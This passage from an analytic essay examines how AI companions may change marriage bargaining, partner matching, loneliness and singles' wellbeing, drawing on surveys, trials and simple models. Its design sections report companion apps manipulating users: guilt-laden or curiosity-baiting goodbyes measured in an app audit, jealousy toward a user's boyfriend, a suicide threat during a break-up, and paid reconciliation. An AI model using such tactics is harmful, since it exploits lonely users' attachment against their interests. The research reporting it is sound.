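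Companions could also reduce the value of what a partner contributes. Angrist describes an argument by the economist Shoshana Grossbard-Shechtman that spouses do work for each other that can also be bought. Companions are a substitute for a spouse's listening and reassurance. If wives do more of this work than husbands, a husband's companion would weaken his wife's position because he would need her less. It might also spare her a tiring job, so she could lose influence but gain free time. No study has measured either effect.

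If spouses could make binding promises when they married, only the partner market at that time would matter, and AI companions would affect only new couples. Chiappori and colleagues doubt that such promises hold, because neither spouse can promise never to divorce. If they are right, companions that became available ten years into a marriage could still change its terms.

### Refusing a bad marriage

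Supporters of AI companions could argue that they make women less afraid of being alone, and so more able to turn down men who would treat them badly. Zilan Qian made a related point to The Irish Times, linking Chinese women's interest in AI boyfriends to feminism, greater media attention to domestic violence, and discrimination at work. On this view, women are better off without some of the marriages that companions prevent, so forecasters would be wrong to count every lost couple as a loss.

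Evidence from divorce law supports the argument. Chiappori and colleagues cite research by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who found that suicide among women, domestic violence, and murders of women by their partners all fell in American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Easier divorce could protect a wife even if she stays, because her husband knows she can leave.

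An AI companion strengthens a woman's bargaining position much less than the right to divorce does. It does not pay the rent, look after children or protect her from a violent husband, and women often stay in a marriage because of these needs. A companion should help most when a woman has her own income and mainly fears loneliness, which fits an educated woman in Shanghai better than a wife in a poor village. Some men may respond to losing influence by becoming more controlling, as the research on men guarding their partners suggests.

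Women also get better terms only if enough men will marry on those terms. If women refuse unequal marriages and men refuse equal ones, more people of both sexes stay single, and the women avoid a bad marriage without getting a good one. Chinese parents' saving suggests that men's families will pay a great deal to keep their sons from staying single. But a groom's family may find it easier to offer an apartment than a husband who shares the housework.

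### When standards rise

Companions can also break up couples without giving either partner more power, by raising people's standards. A better outside option makes life alone more attractive, whereas higher standards make life with the partner less satisfying. Both make a break-up more likely, but they affect couples who stay together differently.

In the earlier example, the man and woman each had 13. Suppose the man gets used to a companion that is always attentive, and his partner's ordinary tiredness begins to bother him. If that lowers the couple's total from 26 to 22 while each would still have 10 alone, each now gets 11. Both are worse off, and the man has gained no leverage because he would be no happier on his own. If the total falls below 20, they separate.

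A companion could raise a man's standards and improve his outside option at the same time. If it raised what he would have alone to 12, he would have 12 and she would have 10, the same total of 22 they would have together, so staying together would give them no gain to divide. The better outside option would raise him from 11 to 12, but because of his higher standards he would still have less than the 13 he had before companions.

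Husbands can meet some of the standards that AI companions set more easily than others. A woman who notices how much she enjoys a companion asking about her day can ask her husband to do the same, and he may like it too, which would raise the couple's total well-being. But he cannot be awake at every hour or agree with everything she says, so if she wants that, he has nothing to offer in a negotiation.

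More than half of the regular users in *Secret Soulmates* wished their partner behaved more like the AI, but the survey did not establish which behaviour they wanted or whether they had asked their partner for it. Heavy users reported less stable relationships, which either higher standards or a better outside option would explain. They also reported more satisfaction, which counts against the idea that AI companions simply make people think less of their partners.

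## Wellbeing of people without partners and of companion users

AI companions could change the wellbeing of their users and of people who stay single because others have stopped looking for partners. Counts of couples and estimates of bargaining power don't measure these effects. To judge the second effect, a forecaster needs to know how much being single harms people who want a partner.

### Unmarried men in rural Guizhou

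The clearest evidence comes from villages where women are very scarce. *High sex ratios in rural China* (Zhou and Hesketh, 2017) surveyed 2,268 men aged 20 to 40 in 48 villages in Guizhou. Both counties had at least 150 men per 100 women, partly because many young women leave to work in cities and marry there. Registers from 36 of the villages show that men's prospects shrink quickly with age, with 2 unmarried men for every unmarried woman at ages 20 to 24, 13 at ages 30 to 34, and 75 at ages 35 to 39 (302 men and 4 women).

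The researchers treated unpartnered men of 30 or over as unlikely ever to marry and compared them with three other groups.

| | Never married, 30–40 | Married, 30–40 | No partner, 20–29 | Partner, 20–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 957 | 535 | 382 | 394 |
| Average depression score (0 to 63) | 17.2 | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| Moderate or severe depression | 38.5% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 21.0% |
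| Low self-esteem | 32.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Would like to kill themselves, or would given the chance | 11.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Among men in their twenties, having a partner made almost no difference to wellbeing. A gap between single and partnered men appeared after 30, when marriage became unlikely, which suggests that losing hope of marrying does more harm than being single.

The never-married men were also poorer, and 58 per cent had only primary schooling, compared with 21 per cent of married men their age. After Zhou and Hesketh adjusted for schooling, perceived wealth and ethnicity, married men still scored about 4.5 points lower on depression, compared with 4.9 points before adjustment.

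The survey questioned each man once, so it is possible that depressed men found it harder to marry. But that would only concentrate unhappy men in the unmarried group as they aged, without making men as a whole more depressed. The averages in the table imply that men in their thirties were more depressed overall than men in their twenties, provided that more than about a tenth of the men in their thirties had never married, which is likely where men so outnumber women. Other differences between the age groups, such as the older men's poorer access to secondary school when growing up, could explain part of the gap.

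Never-married men also scored higher on aggression (36.4 against 33.5 for married men, on a scale from 12 to 60), yet there was very little violence in the villages. Zhou and Hesketh suggest that the men turn their anger inward, and found no evidence that these men threaten public order. They also cite research in Japan that found higher suicide rates where men outnumbered women. Incels' distress also seems to show up more in suicidal thoughts than in violence.

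### People who chose to be single and people who did not

Zhou and Hesketh report that unmarried men in the United States and Japan are only slightly more depressed than married men, partly because people there accept single life more readily. In rural Guizhou, people see staying unmarried as a personal failure, and a wife and children provide farm labour and support in old age. The Guizhou figures would therefore overstate the harm to most Americans who stay single.

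The survey did not ask the men whether they wanted to marry. Zhou and Hesketh inferred from age and local custom that the men had not chosen to be single. That inference is reasonable in these villages but not among companion users. A survey might record someone as not looking for a partner whether they chose to be single, at least for now, because a companion satisfies them, or turned to a companion after years of rejection without choosing to be single.

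This distinction could reverse the forecast for men in case A, which leaves 54 more men without a partner but 46 fewer looking for one without success. If companions make up for the lack of a partner and the 100 men who withdrew are content, the number of unhappily single men falls, but if those 100 are as unhappy as the Guizhou bachelors, the number rises.

### Relief after a conversation

Several experiments show that talking to a companion briefly eases loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues compared talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes with talking to another person and with other activities. Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 among the 54 people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, and by a similar amount among the 46 who talked to a person. Divided by the typical spread of scores, the falls were 0.25 and 0.24, which are both small.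 Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and people who sat alone doing nothing became about 5 points lonelier.

In a second, week-long experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a standardised fall of 0.20. But the relief did not appear to build up over the week, because loneliness fell at least as fast in the group without a companion.

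In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, the effect on loneliness depended on the instructions given to the same model. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, a businesslike assistant lowered it by 2.1, and a chatbot limited to grammar and arithmetic did not lower it. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, which accounted for most of its advantage.

### Loneliness after several weeks

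Trials that measure loneliness after weeks give less favourable results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people became very slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or holidays could have caused both changes.

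People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier than their starting scores predicted (coefficient 0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4 with a standard deviation of 0.77). They also socialised less (−0.05, on a scale from 0 to 5) and depended more on the chatbot emotionally (0.10, on a scale from 1 to 5). Participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. A person whose month went badly might have talked more, so these figures do not show that longer use caused loneliness.

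*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik) describes a French trial with the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. The researchers asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial covered 12,365 adults. The AI group found the conversations pleasant, but they ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested that such conversations may sometimes prolong brooding and make people slightly less inclined to go out.

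This trial is the strongest evidence that regular personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier. But it was large enough to detect a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the harm could be small. It also measured the effect of instructing people to talk to AI, and people who seek out a companion may react differently.

Two smaller trials found neither benefit nor harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ in loneliness or social health, but only 155 people finished, too few to detect an effect as small as those De Freitas and colleagues measured. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with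 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who texted a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

| Study | People | Length | Compared with | Effect of the chatbot on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 296 | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell straight after the conversation |
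| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 1 week | Only reporting loneliness | Fell after each session, with no sign of a build-up |
| UBC Psychology | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | No better than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No detectable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Higher among heavier users |
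| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Carrying on as usual | Rose |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues measured it minutes after a conversation, while the longer trials measured it after weeks. A companion could lift someone's mood every evening while their loneliness grew over the month because they saw fewer people. The student trial fits this explanation, since PsyPost reports that the chatbot group's negative moods eased immediately after chatting.

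### Users followed for a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after adjusting for their wellbeing at the first. The researchers conclude that this is mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people, but their estimates suggest that this explains only about a quarter of the link. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intense went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and each additional standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a fall in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations, out of about 0.08 in total. The remaining 0.06 was not statistically significant.

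The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether heavier use came before people saw less of each other. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn found signs that chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other among more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

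Effects also seem to differ between users. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports on another Stanford study of Character.AI, which found that companions appeared to reinforce loneliness, particularly in people with small social networks. These people may have the most to gain from a companion, but they have the fewest people to turn to if it disappoints them.

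### What people in AI romances describe

The trials and surveys provide little evidence about romantic use. Only about 4 per cent of the continuing users in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up described their chatbots as romantic or intimate partners. The best evidence on romantic users comes from interviews, which can show possible effects but not how common they are.

Most of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants thought their AI relationship had been good for them overall. One woman described lying on the floor in tears before an exam until her companion calmed her. Another took her medication more reliably, and a man stopped both his medication and his therapy because he felt less anxious. He considered this a success, but a companion is a poor substitute for a doctor in deciding whether to stop treatment.

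Several participants also found it hard to stop. One skipped classes to chat, and another compared being without her companion to drug withdrawal. Seven broke up with their companions, and five of them went back. Four said their relationship might one day extend beyond the computer, for example after death.

The 30 people interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* also reported both benefits and harms, and the researchers concluded that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. This could explain why experiences vary, but it is hard to test because both good and bad outcomes would fit it. Aalto University describes interviews with 18 active users who had often turned to companions in periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A comparison of users with non-users would therefore make companions look harmful even if companions had no effect.

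### Relief now, fewer partners later

An AI companion could help someone at first but leave them worse off in the long run. Because it eases their loneliness, they have less reason to look for a partner, and they meet fewer people. By the time they start looking again, many possible partners are in couples, so they rely on the companion more.

A simple calculation shows how much relief a companion would need to provide to make up for this. Suppose a single person has the same chance p of finding a lasting partner each year. Over ten years, the expected number of years without a partner is

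(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)¹⁰.

If p is 15 per cent, the person has 4.6 years alone and 5.4 with a partner. If a companion lowers p to 10 per cent, the person has 5.9 years alone and 4.1 with a partner, a loss of 1.3 partnered years. To make up for that loss, the companion must provide at least 22 per cent (1.3 ÷ 5.9) of the wellbeing that a partner would add, in each of the 5.9 years alone.

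| Yearly chance of a partner without the companion | Yearly chance with it | Years with a partner out of ten, without the companion | Years with a partner out of ten, with it | Relief needed to break even, as a share of a partner's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 5.4 | 5.4 | None |
| 15% | 10% | 5.4 | 4.1 | 22% |
| 15% | 0% | 5.4 | 0 | 54% |
| 1% | 0.67% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2% |

All these probabilities are invented for illustration. The calculation also assumes that the companion helps only while the person is single and that couples never part. Over thirty years instead of ten, the 22 per cent rises to about 35 per cent, because someone who misses a partner early loses more years with one. If companions make people lonelier over time, as in the French trial, users are worse off while single and also lose years with a partner.

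Experiments support the claim that AI companions bring immediate relief, but the evidence that users then look less for a partner is weaker. The French trial found that people spent less time with friends and family, but it did not measure dating. PsyPost describes experiments in which students felt less need for human support after imagining a chatbot comforting them, though what people imagine is weak evidence of what they do over months.

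Guingrich and Graziano found that on days 7 and 14, people using Replika wanted company and someone to talk to more than people playing word games did (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). The difference was gone by day 21. The chatbot may have made people want company or left them unsatisfied, but it did not make them feel that they needed nobody.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to a companion after a break-up and deleted it two months later, when she was enjoying time with her friends again. Another credited her companion with giving her the confidence to make friends at college. But a third had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and a fourth said she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family because she had already had an ideal relationship with an AI. The fourth might therefore marry sooner because of the companion, and a forecaster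 who counted only couples would miss that she had given up on marrying for love.

People could also become attached to AI companions without feeling much better. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were designed to build a relationship with the user and others to avoid one. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging, but the lead fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same weeks, people became sadder when conversations ended, so they seemed to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. Their psychological and social health did not discernibly benefit.

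Companions are not always especially habit-forming, however. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People who choose a companion and grow attached to it may behave differently from people paid to try one.

### Data that would reveal the trap

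A trial would need to recruit single people who are looking for a partner, give a random half of them an AI companion, and follow everyone for several years. It would need to measure loneliness at random times of day, because asking only after conversations with the companion would capture the immediate relief but miss any loneliness that came later. It would also need to count the messages participants send to potential partners and the dates they go on, since people may feel they are still looking when they have almost stopped.

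| Companion group compared with the others | If the trap is real | If companions help people look | If users had already given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness straight after a conversation | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Dates in the first year | Fewer | More | The same |
| Share with a partner after several years | Lower | Higher | The same |
| Loneliness after several years | Higher | Lower | The same, or lower if the relief lasts |

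Researchers cannot distinguish the three explanations from loneliness straight after a conversation, although it is the easiest outcome to measure. They could do so within a year by counting dates. If 15 per cent of the comparison group and 10 per cent of the companion group found a partner in the first year, a trial would need about 680 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than the French trial recruited, but participants would have to stay much longer.

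Researchers could also ask some established users to stop using their companions for several months. If they started dating again, the companions had probably been keeping them from dating, and the effect would be reversible. If they became lonelier and still did not date, the companions had probably been a comfort to people who would not have looked for a partner anyway.

### When the alternative is nothing

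The trap matters little to someone who was never likely to find a partner. In the last row of the calculation, the yearly chance of finding a partner without a companion is 1 per cent, and a companion is worth having if it provides just 2 per cent of a partner's benefit. A man of 37 in one of the Guizhou villages, where there are 75 unmarried men for every unmarried woman, loses very little if he stops looking.

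Even modest relief matters to people who are lonely. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger said a chatbot cannot replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". Without a similar group for comparison, a drop in loneliness is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because people often sign up for help when they feel worst and then improve even without it.

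This reply has two limits. The first is that a person without a prospective partner may still have other people in their life. In the student trial, texting a randomly chosen stranger reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot designed to be supportive. An AI companion that takes time away from friends or family could therefore harm even someone who will never marry.

People can also be wrong about their chances of marrying. In Guizhou, the registers support a man's belief that he will not marry, but a 26-year-old man who believes the same in an American city with a balanced sex ratio is probably mistaken. An AI companion that makes it easier for him to give up looking for a partner could harm him.

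An AI companion might ease the Guizhou men's loneliness, but it cannot work the land, support them in old age or stop relatives from treating them as failures.

### People who lose possible partners

Most studies of companions measure only the user's wellbeing, but withdrawal also affects people who are still looking for a partner. In case A, it helps some of them and harms others. At the original rate of one third, about 313 of the 940 women still looking would end up single. In case A, 327 do, so other people's withdrawal leaves about 14 more women single. Among the 900 men still looking, about 13 fewer are single. If 100 men withdrew and no women did, about 36 more women and 31 fewer men would be single.

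Those extra women are not single by choice, so the evidence on involuntary singlehood applies to them more directly than to contented companion users. But the Guizhou survey covered only men, in a place where almost everyone expects to marry, so a forecaster has no good estimate of how much these women would suffer. Women who find a partner could also be worse off, because case B predicts less favorable terms for them even when nobody withdraws.

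Zhang and colleagues point out that human relationships are reciprocal, so when a companion user spends less time with friends and family, those people also lose company and support. A trial that compares users with non-users doesn't measure this loss. If many people took up companions, non-users would become lonelier as well, and the gap between the two groups could shrink while both were worse off.

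A forecaster should therefore report the effects on users separately from the effects on everyone else. A companion could be good for a shy man who would otherwise spend his evenings alone and slightly bad for a woman who would have met him. A combined figure would hide the fact that only the man chose the companion.

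## How companion design changes the effects

The forecasts so far treat AI companions as a single product, but one companion might be designed to beg users to stay and another to coach them for a first date. Design determines several of the inputs to the matching rule, so two products with the same number of users could affect a partner market very differently.

| What the design changes | Features likely to change it | Effect in the forecast |
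|---|---|---|
| The value of single life | Warmth, memory, lifelike images, sexual content | Fewer couples, and better terms for the sex that gains more (case B) |
| Time and effort spent looking | Messages that delay leaving, claims of exclusive love, time limits | Full or partial withdrawal (case A) |
| Social skill | Practice at conversation and refusal, or constant agreement | A higher or lower chance of finding and keeping a partner |
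| Standards for a partner | Idealised characters, looks made to order | Less gain from being in a couple, with no extra bargaining power |
| Which sex takes up companions | Male or female characters, explicit pictures, romantic plots | Which sex becomes scarce among the people looking |

The first row has the best experimental support. In the loneliness experiments, instructing the same model to be caring instead of businesslike made it about four times as comforting, at least for a few minutes. The evidence for the other rows comes mostly from interviews.

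### Messages at the moment of leaving

Many people say goodbye to a companion instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12 per cent of those with two newer companions. Among the users who sent the most messages, the share was over half. A farewell lets an app respond just as the user is about to leave.

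The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations per app, in which a language model played the user for four exchanges before they sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative. Common types of manipulation included remarks that the user was leaving too soon, hints that the companion would suffer, and hints that the user would miss something.

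| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carries advertising | Sells paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Software played the users in the 1,200 farewells that the paper's summary describes as real. The apps were real, and they replied manipulatively to 31 per cent of the farewells. The summary gives 37 per cent because it leaves out Flourish, a wellness app. The replies came after only four exchanges, so users don't have to be attached to a companion before they receive such messages.

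The team then ran an experiment to test whether the messages keep people chatting. After a 15-minute chat with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 adults sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. People who got a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average. People who read that Jessie wanted to say one more thing stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer, by 26 to 47 seconds.

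Curiosity explained much of the extra time people spent after the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages they sent after other replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a sample of 250 conversations that had continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite to the software. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a longer one.

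These effects are large in relative terms but small in minutes. Weighted by how often the five commercial apps used each tactic, the extra time averages about 40 seconds per manipulative reply, or 15 seconds per goodbye. Ten goodbyes a day would add two and a half minutes. Young single American men without a degree had already added 34 minutes of solitary screen leisure a day before today's companions existed. Farewell messages alone would therefore take up little of the time people might otherwise spend meeting someone.

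These design features could matter more if they brought users back more often or made them feel responsible for the companion. A single session with a stranger called Jessie could not show whether they do. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its reply to her goodbye made her doubt the decision.

Companies also have to consider how many customers the messages drive away. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for a reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 70 for a plea not to leave. The "one more thing" reply averaged 43, about the same as the neutral one. Participants only imagined using the app, but the result suggests that competition could lead companies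 to drop the clingiest messages and keep the one that held people longest.

### Claims of exclusive love

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examined how companions behaved towards 16 young people, using interviews and, for 13 of them, parts of their chat histories. Some companions discouraged contact with other people. When one woman mentioned her boyfriend, her companion's messages became jealous, so she started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend". While she was visiting her boyfriend's city, she got notifications asking why she was with a person instead of the companion.

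Another woman's companion, which a different user had based on a possessive man in a novel, told her to change her dress before a party and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. Her case also shows that a possessive design can shorten withdrawal. She left, was too frightened to try another AI relationship, and told the researchers she would watch for possessiveness in the men she dated.

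Gentler messages may delay users' search for a partner longer than jealous ones do, because they give users no reason to leave. A third woman told her companion she was afraid of starting college single. It replied that she would meet plenty of people, and added "you have me", which is when she began to see it as a person. When she later wanted to go out and meet people, it agreed that she should and reminded her that it was always there in the meantime. In the forecast's terms, jealousy adds to the downsides of dating, while reassurance raises the value of staying single.

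Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomised experiment by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues, *Love, Actually?* (2026). It found that, for some groups, investing in a companion takes time and energy away from relationships with other people. This is more direct evidence of partial withdrawal than any survey of users. A forecaster still needs to know which groups these were, because the effect on a partner market depends on their sex and whether they were single.

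### Constant agreement

Companions that always agree could reduce both the effort people put into dating and their skill at it. One participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was smart and protected her from being hurt. She came to trust its judgment more and asked for it more often. Anyone who keeps looking for a partner gets hurt fairly often, so advice like this, repeated over months, might lead a user to stop looking.

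Another woman, interviewed by Chen and Hiniker, felt that months of one-sided support from her companion had made her worse at comforting other people. She also said it had taught her to pause before reacting and to be more patient with people who lashed out at her. Both may be true, because receiving comfort and giving it are different skills, and she never had to comfort the companion.

A companion's agreement can also change users' standards for partners. One man realised that he wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient", like the companion he had created, though he knew this was unrealistic. Another used Grok as a model of perfection and said it helped him notice people's bad qualities. Higher standards can also be reasonable. A woman whose former boyfriend never listened decided after using a companion that she wanted someone who did. If she turned down another man like him,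 the partner market might produce one fewer couple, but she might still be better off.

One woman who kept up relationships with both people and an AI found that this gave her a clearer idea of what people can realistically do. If that is generally true, an AI's agreement should distort standards most among users who see few other people.

### Looks made to order

Many apps let users choose a companion's face and body. One man preferred Nomi to Replika because Nomi's pictures looked like a normal person, and was drawn to Kindroid because it could make explicit pictures. Another man tried to leave Kindroid but returned, partly because its characters could wave and move their mouths as they talked. Appearance made the companions more attractive to both men, which in the forecast raises the value of single life.

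*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that supports this for lifelike presentation more generally. Companions that imitate emotional intelligence could improve users' mental health while harming their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared in the user's surroundings through augmented reality than when it used basic text. Making a companion more lifelike would then increase both users' comfort and their withdrawal from offline relationships.

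People who design a perfect face for a companion may plausibly become fussier about real ones, but the interviews offer only a loose parallel. One woman's companion played a multimillionaire chief executive, and she began to think that such men might be easy to find. Her impression was about wealth, not looks, and she had already corrected it herself.

Appearance also affects which sex uses a product. Young American men are twice as likely as young women to use a companion for sexual purposes, so an app that sells explicit pictures will probably attract more men than women. If the app removed the pictures, some of those men would leave, and the remaining users would be more evenly split. Chinese developers, who cannot sell such pictures, have built romances for women. A forecaster who knows what a popular new product offers can therefore make a rough guess about which sex it will draw away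 from dating.

### Paying for closeness

One participant's AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they argued, and she had to win him back. Her app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day, and arguments used them up quickly, so she had to pay to make up with him. Chen and Hiniker treat this as an example of "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's wish to build and look after relationships.

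How a company earns money affects what it gains from keeping users. Advertising pays for time in the app, and subscriptions pay for renewals. Neither pays the company when a user finds a partner and leaves. In the audit, the apps with advertising sent more manipulative replies on average than Replika and Character.ai, which have no advertising. But Chai has advertising and sent the fewest of the five commercial apps, so funding is at most part of the explanation. Flourish had no paid extras and sent no manipulative replies, but its purpose is also different.

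Price could also work against withdrawal. A free limit of a few dozen messages a day shortens conversations for users who don't pay, and a man who pays $40 for a companion may expect more from it than one who pays nothing. Which effect is larger would depend on how many users pay, which companies rarely publish.

### Practising conversation and refusal

A companion could also make people better at dating. *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* (Petrova, 2026) describes the clearest attempt at this, a study by David Lafortune and colleagues in Montreal. They recruited 32 heterosexual men who had been single for at least a year and were unhappy about it. Each man used a simulated dating app called Kindling to talk to "Marie", a chatbot with a life story, hobbies and opinions.

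The session had three 15-minute stages. The men first practised small talk, then talked about their feelings and past relationships. In the final stage, Marie showed no romantic interest in them. Between stages, each man discussed his thoughts with a psychotherapist who stayed in the room. The men felt more confident and attractive during the first two stages and less so after the rejection, but none needed the therapist to step in because of panic or severe sadness.

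Over the next three months, the men reported less anxiety, loneliness and sexual distress than before the session. Their hostility, rigid beliefs about gender and tendency to blame women did not change. These results give little reason to expect that one rehearsal session would make resentful men safer partners.

The study had no control group, so the men may have felt better because they spent an afternoon with a sympathetic therapist, or they might have recovered anyway. Almost all of them were white and highly educated. The team has not yet tested whether practicing helped the men with real women, so the study shows that men will accept this kind of product but not that it leads to more dates.

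Some ordinary users also reported learning from their companions. One woman said she learned to tell a boyfriend when she was upset instead of exploding later. A man whose former girlfriend had disliked him talking to anyone said his companion encouraged him, and he thought it had made him a better future boyfriend. These accounts fit Zhao's survey, in which people who felt more competent after virtual romances were more inclined to marry. These are all self-assessments, and a future partner might judge their skills differently.

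### Features that might bring people back to dating

Disagreement seems a natural remedy for a companion's constant agreement, but only if the companion doesn't give in. One woman confessed her love to DeepSeek, a general-purpose chatbot, which replied that she should love someone in the real world. She kept asking for three or four days and told it that the refusals hurt her, and it finally said yes. A companion that gives in like this teaches users that persistence overcomes refusal, which is a bad lesson to take into dating. Marie's refusal in the Kindling study was firmer because the researchers had programmed the whole stage around it.

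The same case shows a difficulty with encouraging people to meet others, because this woman took the advice as a rejection. Another woman gained the confidence to make friends at college from a companion that encouraged her and also told her she was funny and clever. Advice to meet people may work better from a companion that the user already trusts, though that requires the attachment that the advice is meant to weaken.

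Time limits have some indirect support. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* notes that, in the OpenAI study that included the four-week ChatGPT trial, total time spent predicted users' emotional engagement better than any other factor. But participants chose how long to talk, so limiting a lonely person's hours might remove the comfort without reducing the loneliness. At least one of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who had to put her phone in a drawer to study, would have welcomed help limiting her use.

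Companies could also introduce users to one another. The evidence for this is the trial in which students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely than those who texted a chatbot. For users who want a partner, however, the app's gender imbalance would limit introductions. If seven in ten users of an American companion app are men, then 100 heterosexual users could form at most 30 couples, leaving at least 40 men without a match. Matching users across mostly male and mostly female products would help, but companies have little reason to send paying customers to a competitor.

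### Two products in the same market

To see how much design could matter, suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women are looking for a partner, and that 200 of the men and 120 of the women use a companion. In one version, they all use a product designed to retain users, which delays goodbyes, agrees with everything and presents itself as the only love they need. In the other, they all use a product designed for rehearsal, which practises conversation with them, sometimes refuses them and sends them out to meet people.

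If half the users of the retention-driven product stop looking for a partner, 100 men and 60 women withdraw, which is case A. If one in ten users of the rehearsal product stops looking, 20 men and 12 women withdraw. In case B, nobody stops looking but single life improves for men. Suppose it improves by 0.2 units with the retention-driven product and 0.05 with the rehearsal product. The withdrawal rates and the sizes of the improvements are all guesses, and no survey rules out either withdrawal rate.

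| | Retention-driven product | Rehearsal-oriented product |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stop looking | 100 men, 60 women | 20 men, 12 women |
| Couples lost through withdrawal (case A) | 54 | 11 |
| Transfer to wives (case A) | −0.065 | −0.012 |
| Couples lost through better single life (case B) | 23 | 6 |
| Transfer to wives (case B) | −0.10 | −0.025 |
| Couples lost if both happen | 75 | 16 |

The last row is an upper limit. People may stop looking because single life has improved, in which case the calculation counts the same change twice. Either way, the retention-driven product reduces the number of couples by four or five times as much, with the same number of users.

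The rehearsal product could even increase the number of couples if practice makes people better partners. To recover the 11 lost couples, G would have to rise from 2 to about 2.10. That would require each user who kept looking to become worth about a third of a unit more to a partner, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of personal tastes. This would be a large effect for a chatbot, and far larger than the Kindling study can support.

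Comparing users of a rehearsal app with users of a devoted AI girlfriend would exaggerate the difference between the products' effects. People who still want a partner are more likely to choose the rehearsal app, and people who have given up are more likely to choose the girlfriend. The rehearsal app's users would therefore go on more dates even if neither product affected anyone.

### When users switch products

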